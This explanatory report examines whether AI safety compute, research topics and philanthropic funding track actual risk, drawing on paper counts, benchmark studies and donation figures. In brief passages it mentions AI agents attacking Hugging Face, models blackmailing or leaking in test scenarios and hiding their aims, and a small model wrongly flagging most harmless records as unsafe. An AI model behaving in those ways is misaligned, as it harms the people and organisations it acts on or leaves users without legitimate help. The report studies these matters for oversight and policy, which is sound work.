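A fixed share matches resources to risk poorly because it stays the same whether a company's newest model is harmless or can break into a bank, and the amount it provides grows with the company's supply of chips. IFP, a think tank, proposes a conditional rule. Experts would set thresholds in advance by defining which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. Only a company that passed one of these thresholds would have a reason to move resources to safety, to making society more resilient, or to spreading the uses of existing AI.

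The AI Futures Project prefers a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk. A company near the ceiling could do more safety research, choose a safer design or slow down, whichever reduced the risk most cheaply. This rule comes closest to tying safety spending to risk, but it depends on risk estimates, and experts' estimates still differ by more than a factor of 100. The project also expects companies to press the assessors to lower their estimates. A minimum share for safety is a cruder rule, but an auditor can check whether a company meets it.

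### What a larger share could achieve

Gan offers a way to estimate what more safety compute would buy. At the start of the model's 18-month period, a company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and its probability in each month is roughly

danger = [h + (k × speed of progress)] × e^(−S)

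Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use for a month, and k is the danger of each further step in capability. Both depend on how capable the AI already is. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which starts at zero and reduces all later danger. It grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%))

At the starting safety share of 5% of compute, safety knowledge (S) grows by 0.086 a month, so eight months of research halve all later danger. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company also learns by watching the models it already uses. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so raising the safety share from 5% to 20% makes knowledge grow only one and a half times as fast.

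Gan then asks how much a regulator could reduce the risk if customers gave up 11.5% of the value they would get from AI services during the period, about two months' worth. If the company spreads the extra safety compute evenly, safety's share rises to 14.8% and customers' share falls to 35.2%. The chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 58%.

Spending more of the safety compute early works better, bringing the chance of catastrophe down to 51%. The company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and returns to 5% by the time AI has made half of its progress. Early safety work protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less because AI models are still weaker and chips scarcer. Capability research still gets half of the compute throughout, so every advance arrives on the same date as before.

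The same plan lowers a starting risk of 25% to 14%, and one of 5% to 2.6%. The result therefore holds even if catastrophe is unlikely, but it depends on how well safety research works, which Gan has no measurement of. The starting risk of 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, which also guesses that careful regulation could cut it to 40%. Gan assumes that a one-year pause would have the same effect and calculates the productivity of safety research from that assumption. All the percentages therefore describe what would happen if these guesses were right.

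The results are less encouraging under other assumptions. If knowledge from one generation of models only partly carries over to the next, spreading extra safety compute evenly lowers the risk from 87% to 77%. If the danger continues at full strength after the 18 months, the risk falls only from 99.98% to 99.25%. More safety research helps in both cases, but relying on it in the second would be a mistake.

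#### Who gives up the compute

The extra compute could also come from capability research. Better models would then reach customers later, but cutting the research share from 50% to 25% extends the 18 months by only about four, because the company's total compute keeps growing. The slower pace also gives safety researchers more time before each advance.

Whether customers or capability research are the better source of extra safety compute depends on how a company uses its compute now. Taking chips from customers hurts more when customers have few. In the model, capability research becomes the better source once it uses more than about 64% of a company's compute. Anthropic's filing shows that at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, which leaves at least 73% for research, internal use and free users. Gan concludes that extra safety compute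 at Anthropic should probably come from capability research, although research's share could be below 64% because the 73% includes free users.

These figures also suggest that Anthropic values progress above immediate revenue. It reports that demand for its compute has exceeded supply, so it could probably sell more to customers today, but it keeps most of its compute for other purposes, mainly research by its own description. Safety research at such a company competes less with this year's profit than with the effort to stay ahead of rivals. The racing argument describes this same pressure, and making customers happier does not reduce it.

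Gan's calculation assumes a regulator who can enforce the division of compute and a company with no aims of its own. No such regulator exists yet. The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September sets no minimum amount of compute for safety research.

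## Does safety research go to the largest risks or to the most popular topics?

An AI company could give a quarter of its compute to safety research and still neglect the largest risks, if its researchers worked on other problems. Published papers are the fullest record of what safety researchers study. The team that measured safety's growing share of papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences also sorted the 2,328 safety papers it found from 2019 to 2026 by main topic. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) sorted 2,182 safety papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025.

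| Topic | What researchers try to do | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva's ten, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out from a model's internals how it reaches its answers | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | Train models to act as people intend | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | Keep models reliable when someone tampers with their inputs | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 286 | 422 |
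| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and answers | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | Help people supervise AI on tasks they can't judge unaided | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Measure abilities such as hacking | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | Watch what models do in use | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm when AI systems interact | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | Detect models that hide their aims | 34 | 14 |
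| Agent foundations | Develop the theory of goal-directed systems | 27 | 37 |
| Control | Limit the harm a model could do even if it had bad aims | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build misbehaving models on purpose, to study them | 5 | 3 |
| Biological risk | Stop AI from helping to make biological weapons | 3 | 1 |
| Other | Policy, strategy, auditing and so on | 36 | 132 |

At the three conferences, the four largest topics account for 73% of the papers. Scheming, control, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together account for 4%, or 1% in Silva's count. The two counts aren't independent, because both include these three conferences and both used versions of the same language model, DeepSeek. The small numbers also depend on definitions. Silva found 11 papers on dangerous-capability tests, while the other team found 55. The other team's count includes two extra years, 2019 and 2026,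 but that probably explains only part of the gap.

### What the counts leave out

Papers are a poor measure of money and staff. Coefficient Giving gave a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, the laboratory that developed AI control, although the three conferences accepted only nine papers on control in eight years. AISI publishes many of its test results as reports rather than as papers.

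Some research also stays unpublished for good reasons. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, while some robustness research could teach attackers how to defeat a company's defences. A detailed demonstration that a model can help someone make a pathogen might also be dangerous to publish.

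Most of the topics are methods, and one method can reduce several dangers. Work on a better chatbot filter counts as safeguards research, but the filter may also stop someone from getting help making a virus. An interpretability tool may reveal that a model is lying. The three papers on biological risk are therefore not the only ones that could reduce it. Reducing some dangers also depends more on engineering than on new papers. If removing dangerous material from training data works as well as AISI's tests suggest, much of the remaining work is for developers to remove it.

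### Comparing the topics with experts' priorities

Judging whether safety research goes to the largest risks requires an estimate of which research would reduce risk the most. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate technical research areas from a list of 105. The experts scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance, or whether solving its problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of damage. They also scored tractability, or whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Multiplying the two average scores gives a rough guide to where extra funding would reduce risk the most.

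The five highest-rated areas were:

1. predicting which new abilities appear as models grow
2. testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
3. testing for deception and scheming
4. monitoring AI agents
5. testing for hacking ability

Dangerous-capability tests, scheming and monitoring cover most of this list, but they account for only 6% of the safety papers at the three conferences.

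This suggests a mismatch, though the evidence is thin. Most of the top areas had ratings from only three or four experts. O'Brien and colleagues mainly recruited people who had published in the listed areas and asked them to rate the areas they knew, so some may have favoured their own work. Only about a tenth of those invited took part.

The experts also rated some areas as important but hard to advance with $10 million. Controlling access to AI systems, for example, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. Most of the areas with the widest gaps between the two scores involve computer security, and they probably need large engineering programmes that would produce few conference papers.

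Some critics dispute which dangers should count. Silva argues that safety research ignores harm to Black people, since only 8 of the 2,182 papers mention race and none names Black communities. The number is low partly because Silva put most research on social bias in a separate class, AI ethics, which had almost as many papers as safety in 2025. It is more worrying that research on the side effects of safety measures also appears under ethics. Someone who read only safety research would miss, for example, several papers which found that filters for toxic language harm people who write in African American English.

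In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) make a similar complaint about chatbot addiction and deskilling, the loss of abilities people no longer practise. Their keyword search of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 found 10 on threats to thinking and mental health. These harms are unlikely to kill millions of people, but more than a billion people use AI, so a small harm to each user could add up to a large one.

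### Why researchers choose the popular topics

Researchers may choose problems because they are easy to measure, rather than because the risk is large. A researcher who can score a method automatically can compare many versions quickly and has a number to publish. About 94% of the safety papers in Silva's count rely on automated metrics, compared with 69% of the ethics papers. Only about 1% of the safety papers study people. Methods for catching a model that hides its aims are much harder to score, because nobody knows for certain what the model's aims are.

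*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found the same preference for what is easy to measure. About 81% cover only risks that their designers defined in advance, and 79% mainly report how often a model passes or fails. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harm.

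A pass rate can be a poor guide to risk. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 98% of test requests about self-harm and 85% of those for sexual content. But in a sample of real conversations, requests for sexual content were about 120 times as common as requests about self-harm. If the test results carry over to ordinary use, multiplying the failure rate by the frequency of requests, as Yu and colleagues do, gives about 800 times as many failures involving sexual content as self-harm. This estimate doesn't account for how much worse a failure involving self-harm could be.

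#### Training and habit

Researchers also tend to choose topics they already know how to study. From 2020 to 2022, the largest safety topic at the three conferences was adversarial robustness, which computer scientists had long studied in image classifiers. Interpretability overtook it in 2023. Delaney and colleagues think interpretability suits universities particularly well, because it doesn't require the largest models and lends itself to publication.

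Collaboration probably reinforces these habits. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. A former trader who built a database of nearly 4,000 papers concluded, in the post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, that most of them serve academic careers and do little to prevent a catastrophe. That is one newcomer's impression, and the database leaves out many blog posts, where some of the less conventional work appears. Arb Research acknowledges a similar bias in its 2025 review of the field, which mostly captures "legible work on legible problems".

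#### The effect of ChatGPT

The timing of the changes suggests that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had a large effect. The number of safety papers in Silva's count jumped from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, a delay consistent with the time research takes to reach a conference. Work on attacking or constraining models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while interpretability and related work fell from 56% to 33%. Agent foundations fell from 18% to under 1%, although the number of papers rose from six to about eight, because nearly all the growth was in other topics.

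Much of this growth may be part of a general move to language models. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that papers on generative AI (AI that produces content such as text and images) increased about tenfold between 2022 and 2025. Safety papers at the three conferences increased about fifteenfold, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of conferences.

The timing also fits a response to risk. ChatGPT gave millions of people a language model they could misuse, so researchers had good reason to study attacks on these models. To separate risk from popularity, we need a danger that has grown but remains hard to study. Biological misuse is one, but some papers may be missing because researchers keep their results secret. Scheming is a better test because they have less reason for secrecy. The number of papers on scheming has grown from almost none in recent years, so researchers have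 responded to the danger, but there are still only 34.

#### Funders and companies

Funders who specialise in safety have tried to direct research towards neglected topics. In 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend $40 million on 21 research areas, including tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. But only about 5% of the safety papers at the three conferences credit Open Philanthropy, and no other philanthropic funder is credited in nearly as many. Most recent safety papers come from outside the dedicated organisations, so these funders can't have chosen most of the topics directly, though researchers may have picked a subject in the hope of a grant they never received.

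The companies' own safety papers are just as concentrated on a few topics, so the habits of outsiders don't fully explain the pattern either. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving human feedback, a form of alignment training, accounted for 39% of the papers and interpretability for 24%. One paper covered model organisms, and none covered multi-agent safety or control, which was then a new subject.

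Companies have a commercial reason to work on human feedback, since it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend customers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes that business incentives increasingly shape companies' research priorities. It finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the leading American universities it tracked, so their choices probably influence academics too.

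Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and designs that are safe from the start, because none offers much commercial benefit. Academics have begun to work on multi-agent safety but still do little on model organisms, which were the subject of only five papers at the three conferences by 2026.

On this evidence, risk affects which topics researchers take up, but the number who work on a topic depends more on whether they can study it with available models and get a publishable score.

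### When safety scores measure general capability

A score can also rise without any safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word in their title for presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. They tested how easily benchmarks allow this:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions.
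2. They found the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most. It captured 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse.

Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is measuring much the same thing. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

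| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
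| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to evade safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks mostly measured general capability. A company can improve its score on these by training a larger model and then advertise the result as safety. Ren and colleagues suggest this happens because people assume that anything a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their work as safety to win grants.

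The study doesn't show that half of safety research is worthless. A model that gives fewer false answers causes fewer accidents, even if it improved only because it was larger. A benchmark that tracks capability across models can still be useful for comparing two training methods on the same model. QuALITY is a reading test that oversight researchers use as a task that is difficult for people to supervise, so its high correlation with capability is little evidence of whether their methods work. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability, the largest topic, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

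Their more useful conclusion is that if scaling will fix a problem anyway, researchers should move to problems that persist or get worse as models grow. By that standard, sycophancy and models' knowledge of weapons deserve more attention than their tendency to repeat common misconceptions.

#### Later tests of AI agents

Newer research gives mixed evidence on whether more capable models are safer. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. Models that knew more also completed more ordinary tasks (a correlation of 60%), but they weren't consistently safer. Knowledge had a correlation of −44% with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 8% with resisting jailbreaks. With about 40 models, these correlations were −16% and 34%. On *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests how safely agents plan long computer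 tasks, more capable models generally did better, though capability alone wasn't enough to make them safe.

Wang and colleagues also found that weak models can look safe. The AgentHarm benchmark gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. The small model Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of 18 models on it. On R-Judge, which tests whether models can identify unsafe actions in records of agents' behavior, the same model wrongly labeled 96% of the harmless records unsafe. R-Judge's main score is also flawed, because a program that always answers "unsafe" would outscore five of the 21 models tested.

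These faults affect decisions about releasing models as well as academic careers. Companies and governments rely partly on such tests to make those decisions, as Bengio and colleagues note, although the tests vary greatly in quality.

### The case for spreading bets

The best defence of the present mix is that nobody can rank the risks reliably, so the field should support many lines of research, just as an investor who can't tell which of ten companies will succeed buys shares in all of them. This uncertainty also favours methods that help against several dangers. If interpretability worked well, researchers could use it to detect scheming, hidden knowledge of weapons and ordinary errors, so it would be useful whichever of these turned out to matter most.

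But the papers aren't spread evenly. An equal division among the 17 topics at the three conferences would give each about 137 papers, but interpretability has 657. If returns are logarithmic, the value of one more paper is a topic's promise divided by the number of papers it already has. Interpretability has 73 times as many papers as control, so another interpretability paper would be worth more than another control paper only if interpretability were more than 73 times as promising. The experts in O'Brien and colleagues' study rated the two almost equally, giving 17.5 out of 25 to validating and applying interpretability methods and 17 to control. The true gap in research is smaller than 73 to 1 because much control research appears outside these conferences, but it would have to be far smaller to justify the present division.

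Popular topics may also be popular because researchers can make progress on them. The experts thought $10 million would achieve a good deal in interpretability, which gives this some support. But quick progress on a benchmark is weak evidence of tractability when scores would have risen anyway as models became more capable. The argument is stronger for red-teaming and safeguards, because more capable models didn't resist jailbreaks any better in Ren and colleagues' tests. Scaling up wasn't solving that problem, so the large number of researchers working on it is easier to justify.

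## Does safety money follow the risk or the fortunes made from AI?

Most philanthropic money for AI safety still comes from the fortune Dustin Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of what Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, donates. The next large sums will probably come from shares in AI companies. Donors who hold those shares can give more when investors expect AI to be profitable, whether or not AI has become more dangerous.

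### How AI shares turn into donations

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has one of the largest holdings, a stake of about 26% that was worth roughly $130 billion when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the stake will fund the Foundation's philanthropy and grows in value as the company succeeds. The Foundation will receive more shares if the company's value reaches a set milestone. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, put the stake at $180 billion after investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in spring 2026.

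The OpenAI Foundation gave away only $7.6 million in 2024. It now plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year on four programmes, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. OpenAI says the safety work the Foundation wants to support includes independent testing, industry standards and basic research. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 would be about 0.14% of the value of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI.

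Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company. At its November 2026 IPO price, their shares were worth nearly $150 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledges aren't binding. They also cover charity in general, so the founders could fulfill them without giving anything to AI safety.

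Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees might give away about $370 billion in total. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, cited this figure in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger said American philanthropy would gain around $40 billion a year if both companies listed their shares and the donors spent 10% of their assets each year. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but less than a tenth of all American giving.

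The $40 billion would be spread across all causes, from malaria to the arts. Coefficient Giving expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. If a quarter of the new money went to AI safety, roughly the share implied by the OpenAI Foundation's first-year plans, the field would gain about $9 billion a year. The funders on Manifund's list expect to give a fifth of that in 2026.

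The 10% rate may be too optimistic. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, and Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* predicts that AI donors, like earlier rich donors, will give at a rate closer to that minimum. Giving at 5% would halve the projection. But Ransohoff thinks annual giving could approach $100 billion if the companies double in value and donors give faster.

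### What has happened since Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. They fell below the offer price within a week and then rose to a record, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The table shows what 80% of the founders' holdings would be worth at each price, ignoring the few shares they planned to sell at the listing.

| Moment | Share price | Value of the founders' pledges |
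|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $120bn |
| High on the first day, 19 November | $115.10 | $166bn |
| Low on 25 November | $73.85 | $107bn |
| Record on 3 December | $122.18 | $177bn |
| If the price fell 80% from the record | $24.44 | $35bn |

In the eight days before the record, the pledges rose in value by two thirds, or about $70 billion. That gain was nearly 40 times what the main funders expect to give to AI safety in all of 2026. The danger from AI did not grow in proportion. Investors were worrying about whether spending on data centres would pay off, and AI shares had also fallen after the head of Nvidia resigned.

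Very little of this wealth is cash yet. Mint reports that each founder planned to sell about 3.4 million shares at the listing. At $83 a share, that comes to $280 million each, or almost $2 billion for all seven. That total is just over 1% of what they own, but slightly more than the main funders are expected to give for the year.

The founders don't need to keep the rest to control the company. Together they hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and each can sell or give away 98% of their ordinary shares before losing a say in how those votes are cast. So the timing of the donations depends mainly on what the founders decide. OpenAI has not gone public yet, so only half of the condition behind Berger's projection has been met.

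### If AI shares fall

The share prices could also collapse. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude had estimated the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that the fortunes of established AI safety funders such as Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also depend heavily on AI. Both invested early in Anthropic.

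An 80% fall would reduce Ransohoff's $370 billion to $74 billion. At a 10% payout, annual giving would drop from $37 billion to $7.4 billion. A quarter of that is $1.85 billion, about what the main funders expect to give in 2026. So the new donors could still double today's funding after a crash, but many might not, because people who have just lost most of their fortune often delay giving.

The damage would be worse if safety organisations had already hired staff because they expected $9 billion a year. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its charitable fund had recently become a large source of AI safety money, and some people had left their jobs to start projects they expected it to support. Donors can prevent a repeat by selling AI shares early and holding safer assets, though they would miss any further rise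 in the share price.

A crash would also make safety work cheaper. If engineers' salaries and chip rents halved, a halved budget would buy as much as before. One of Chen's commenters thought funding would be worth much less after a crash, presumably because powerful AI would be further away.

Companies might cut their own safety work more sharply than donors cut their grants. Anthropic has committed to about $900 billion of long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and about half of that is due by 2030. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. If growth stopped, Anthropic would still have to pay those bills, and it would be tempted to save money by cutting the number of chips used for safety research.

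Whether the risk would fall with the budgets depends on why investors had lost confidence. If AI progress had stalled, the most severe dangers would be further off and a smaller budget could be appropriate. But investors could also lose confidence because cheap open models had taken Anthropic's customers, a worry that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* mentions at the listing. Dangerous abilities would then spread to more people while the companies' shares lost value. A major attack by AI agents could also lower share prices, because governments might respond by shutting models down.

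The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI just as the case for scrutiny grew stronger. The case would grow stronger if prices fell because of competition or an attack, but not if they fell because the technology disappointed.

In the long run, AI wealth loosely follows risk, because more capable models can earn more money and do more harm. Anthropic's revenue rose about 800-fold, from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but few people would claim that the danger rose nearly as much. The recent growth in grants doesn't show whether safety money follows the risk or the fortunes, because both were rising at the same time.

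### Donors who own the companies

Money from AI shares also creates conflicts of interest. Suppose a donor owns $20 billion of Anthropic shares and has pledged 80% of them to charity. A new law delays the release of powerful models, and the share price falls by 10%. The donor personally loses $400 million, while the charities lose $1.6 billion. The pledge doesn't remove the conflict, because even a completely selfless donor might oppose the law to protect the money for good causes.

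This matters because donors pay for some of the closest scrutiny of AI companies. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident with two researchers from METR, another non-profit. Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He argued that governments move too slowly and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. But if grants to such investigators came mainly from AI shareholders, the companies' owners would be paying for the investigations.

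SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices, already has ties to the industry. It gets most of its money from Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. According to the blog post *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on its rating method, and SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. The post accepts that SaferAI's three downgrades suggest its ratings are not simply friendly, but argues that a medical body with similar ties would have to disclose them whatever it concluded.

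Public bodies have similar ties. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Manifund. The institute also tests these companies' models. Nobody has published how much each backer gave.

The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest, since its wealth comes from shares in OpenAI, the company it controls. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* quotes a leader of a critics' coalition who asks whether it is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", referring to OpenAI's chief executive. The Foundation could partly answer this criticism by publishing its safety grants and supporting groups that criticise OpenAI.

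#### Safeguards

In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced an unusual rule for its investments in AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation will give all the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, so Coefficient's AI grants don't grow when those companies do well. Coefficient expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, so the rule has a real cost. The rule doesn't remove the financial interests of other donors who give through Coefficient, some of whom may be Anthropic shareholders. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

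The Astralis Foundation goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. It pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. Astralis hopes to give around $100 million in 2026, which would show that a funder can reach a fair size without that money. But if every funder adopted this rule, the field would have to turn down most of the wealth that Berger expects.

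Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including about $34 million of its main 2026 round. The fund asks outside evaluators to recommend grants, which puts some distance between him and the groups that judge his investments, although he still decides whether to pay. His stated priorities also conflict with his financial interests. They include speed limits on AI, off-switches and laws that would make companies liable for harm.

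Conflicts of interest are more likely to affect which work gets funded than to corrupt individual findings. Technical research on safer models can also help an AI company's business, so its shareholders have little reason to avoid funding it. They would find a campaign to halt the company's main product much less attractive. On the day of the listing, protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Donors without AI shares are most valuable for funding campaigns like this one.

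### China builds advanced AI without independent safety money

Chinese companies build advanced AI models, but Chinese donors give almost nothing to AI safety. An October 2026 study by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that a lack of money limits safety work there more than lower public concern about AI, which is a common explanation. Its writer met many talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full time, but there were only a few poorly funded doctoral places and a handful of jobs.

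According to the study, the main causes are two laws from 2016. The Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. It encourages gifts to causes the state approves of, such as health and education, which received 37% and 25% of donations in 2023. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the security authorities, so an American donor can't simply send money to safety researchers in Beijing. In the years after the laws passed, many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% from within China.

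China has 539 billionaires with $2.2 trillion between them, about a quarter of what American billionaires own, so a lack of rich people doesn't explain the gap. Chinese charities received only about $21 billion in 2023, one twenty-seventh of the American total, and 77% of it came from companies. In the United States, individuals gave 67% and companies 7%, so one person with an unusual concern can do much more there to start a new field.

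ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give $250–600 million a year to AI safety. If Chinese donors gave the same share of a charity sector 27 times smaller, they would provide about $9–22 million a year. That would support at least a few dozen researchers, yet the study finds that independent groups have basically no money. The small size of Chinese philanthropy therefore explains most of the gap in dollars, but not why there is almost no funding at all. The two laws are a plausible further cause. Chinese donors might also care less about AI risk, and the giving figures can't rule that out.

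The Chinese state pays for safety work instead. Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed institute, produced about a tenth of the papers in a database of Chinese research on advanced AI safety. But the institute also builds its own models, so safety research competes with capability research for its budget. China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes began in February 2025 as a network of people already employed elsewhere, with no budget or staff of its own.

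Charity law can't explain the size of the state's own effort, because a government that thought the danger urgent could fund a large safety institute without changing either law. Official beliefs about risk therefore still matter. But the laws do explain why nobody else can make up the difference if officials underestimate the danger. In the United States, by contrast, private donors funded AI safety for about a decade when most people found the subject strange.

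Chinese regulation has also created a commercial market for safety services. Companies must get onto a government list before launching an AI product to the public, and more than 6,000 have done so. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes firms that charge to guide others through this process. Companies buy these services to comply with the rules, so they will spend this money on dangers such as loss of control only if the government makes them test for those dangers.

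### Does the money create the alarm?

Some critics think there is too much money in AI safety, and that it has produced the fear that now seems to justify it. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, claimed that a funded campaign had caused public distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reports that Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology and culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The donors include Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and FTX's Sam Bankman-Fried.

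Weiss-Blatt's total was then more than $1 billion, and by October 2026 it had reached $2.88 billion. That is believable as a running total, since the main funders' giving for 2025 and 2026 alone comes to about $2.4 billion. But a total for the whole field is a poor measure of a publicity campaign, because it combines laboratory research with lobbying. For example, nearly half of what Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2025 was for technical research. *Кто платит за ИИ-панику в мире*, an account of Weiss-Blatt's earlier work on the Latvian news site Press.lv, also mentions property, including an estate near Oxford that cost more than $22 million. A tally of donations leaves out most of what governments and AI companies spend on safety, so it can't show how much of the field depends on these donors.

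The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, gives a larger figure. It claims that a network around Coefficient Giving has already spent $5.9 billion and has pledges of $37.8 billion more. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, calls the New York Post's presentation of these figures deceptive. Only $611 million of the $5.9 billion went to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations combined. Much of the rest may be Coefficient's giving to causes such as global health, since it has given away about $7 billion in total. The $37.8 billion matches an estimate of the value of the Anthropic founders' pledges in early 2026, and those pledges don't commit any money to AI safety.

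The critics are right that a campaign exists. This Week in Startups' *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarises a Washington Post investigation of groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, which work with influencers to spread warnings about superintelligence. People in the field may also have a career interest in the danger being real, because a researcher who concluded that AI posed almost no risk of extinction would have trouble getting another grant to study it.

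But donations don't explain the history of expert concern very well. AI researchers' median estimate of the danger was the same in 2023 as in 2016, when few donors funded AI safety. If donations had caused their concern, the estimate should have risen as donations did. Public concern did rise in 2026, but it jumped after particular events. The blogger Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters grew as much in one week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic as it had in the whole previous year. Campaigners may have helped spread Coxon's warning, but they didn't cause the Hugging Face attack that came before it.

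Another version of the charge is that AI companies themselves exaggerate the danger, either to make their products seem powerful or to win rules that hurt smaller rivals. Zvi replies that companies discourage their employees from discussing existential risk, which would make no sense if the warnings were marketing. This answers the claim about companies well, but not Sacks's claim about donors. The first of the 88 risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have acted in unintended and harmful ways and may do so again. This is further evidence against both claims, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such problems, and philanthropists don't write its prospectus.

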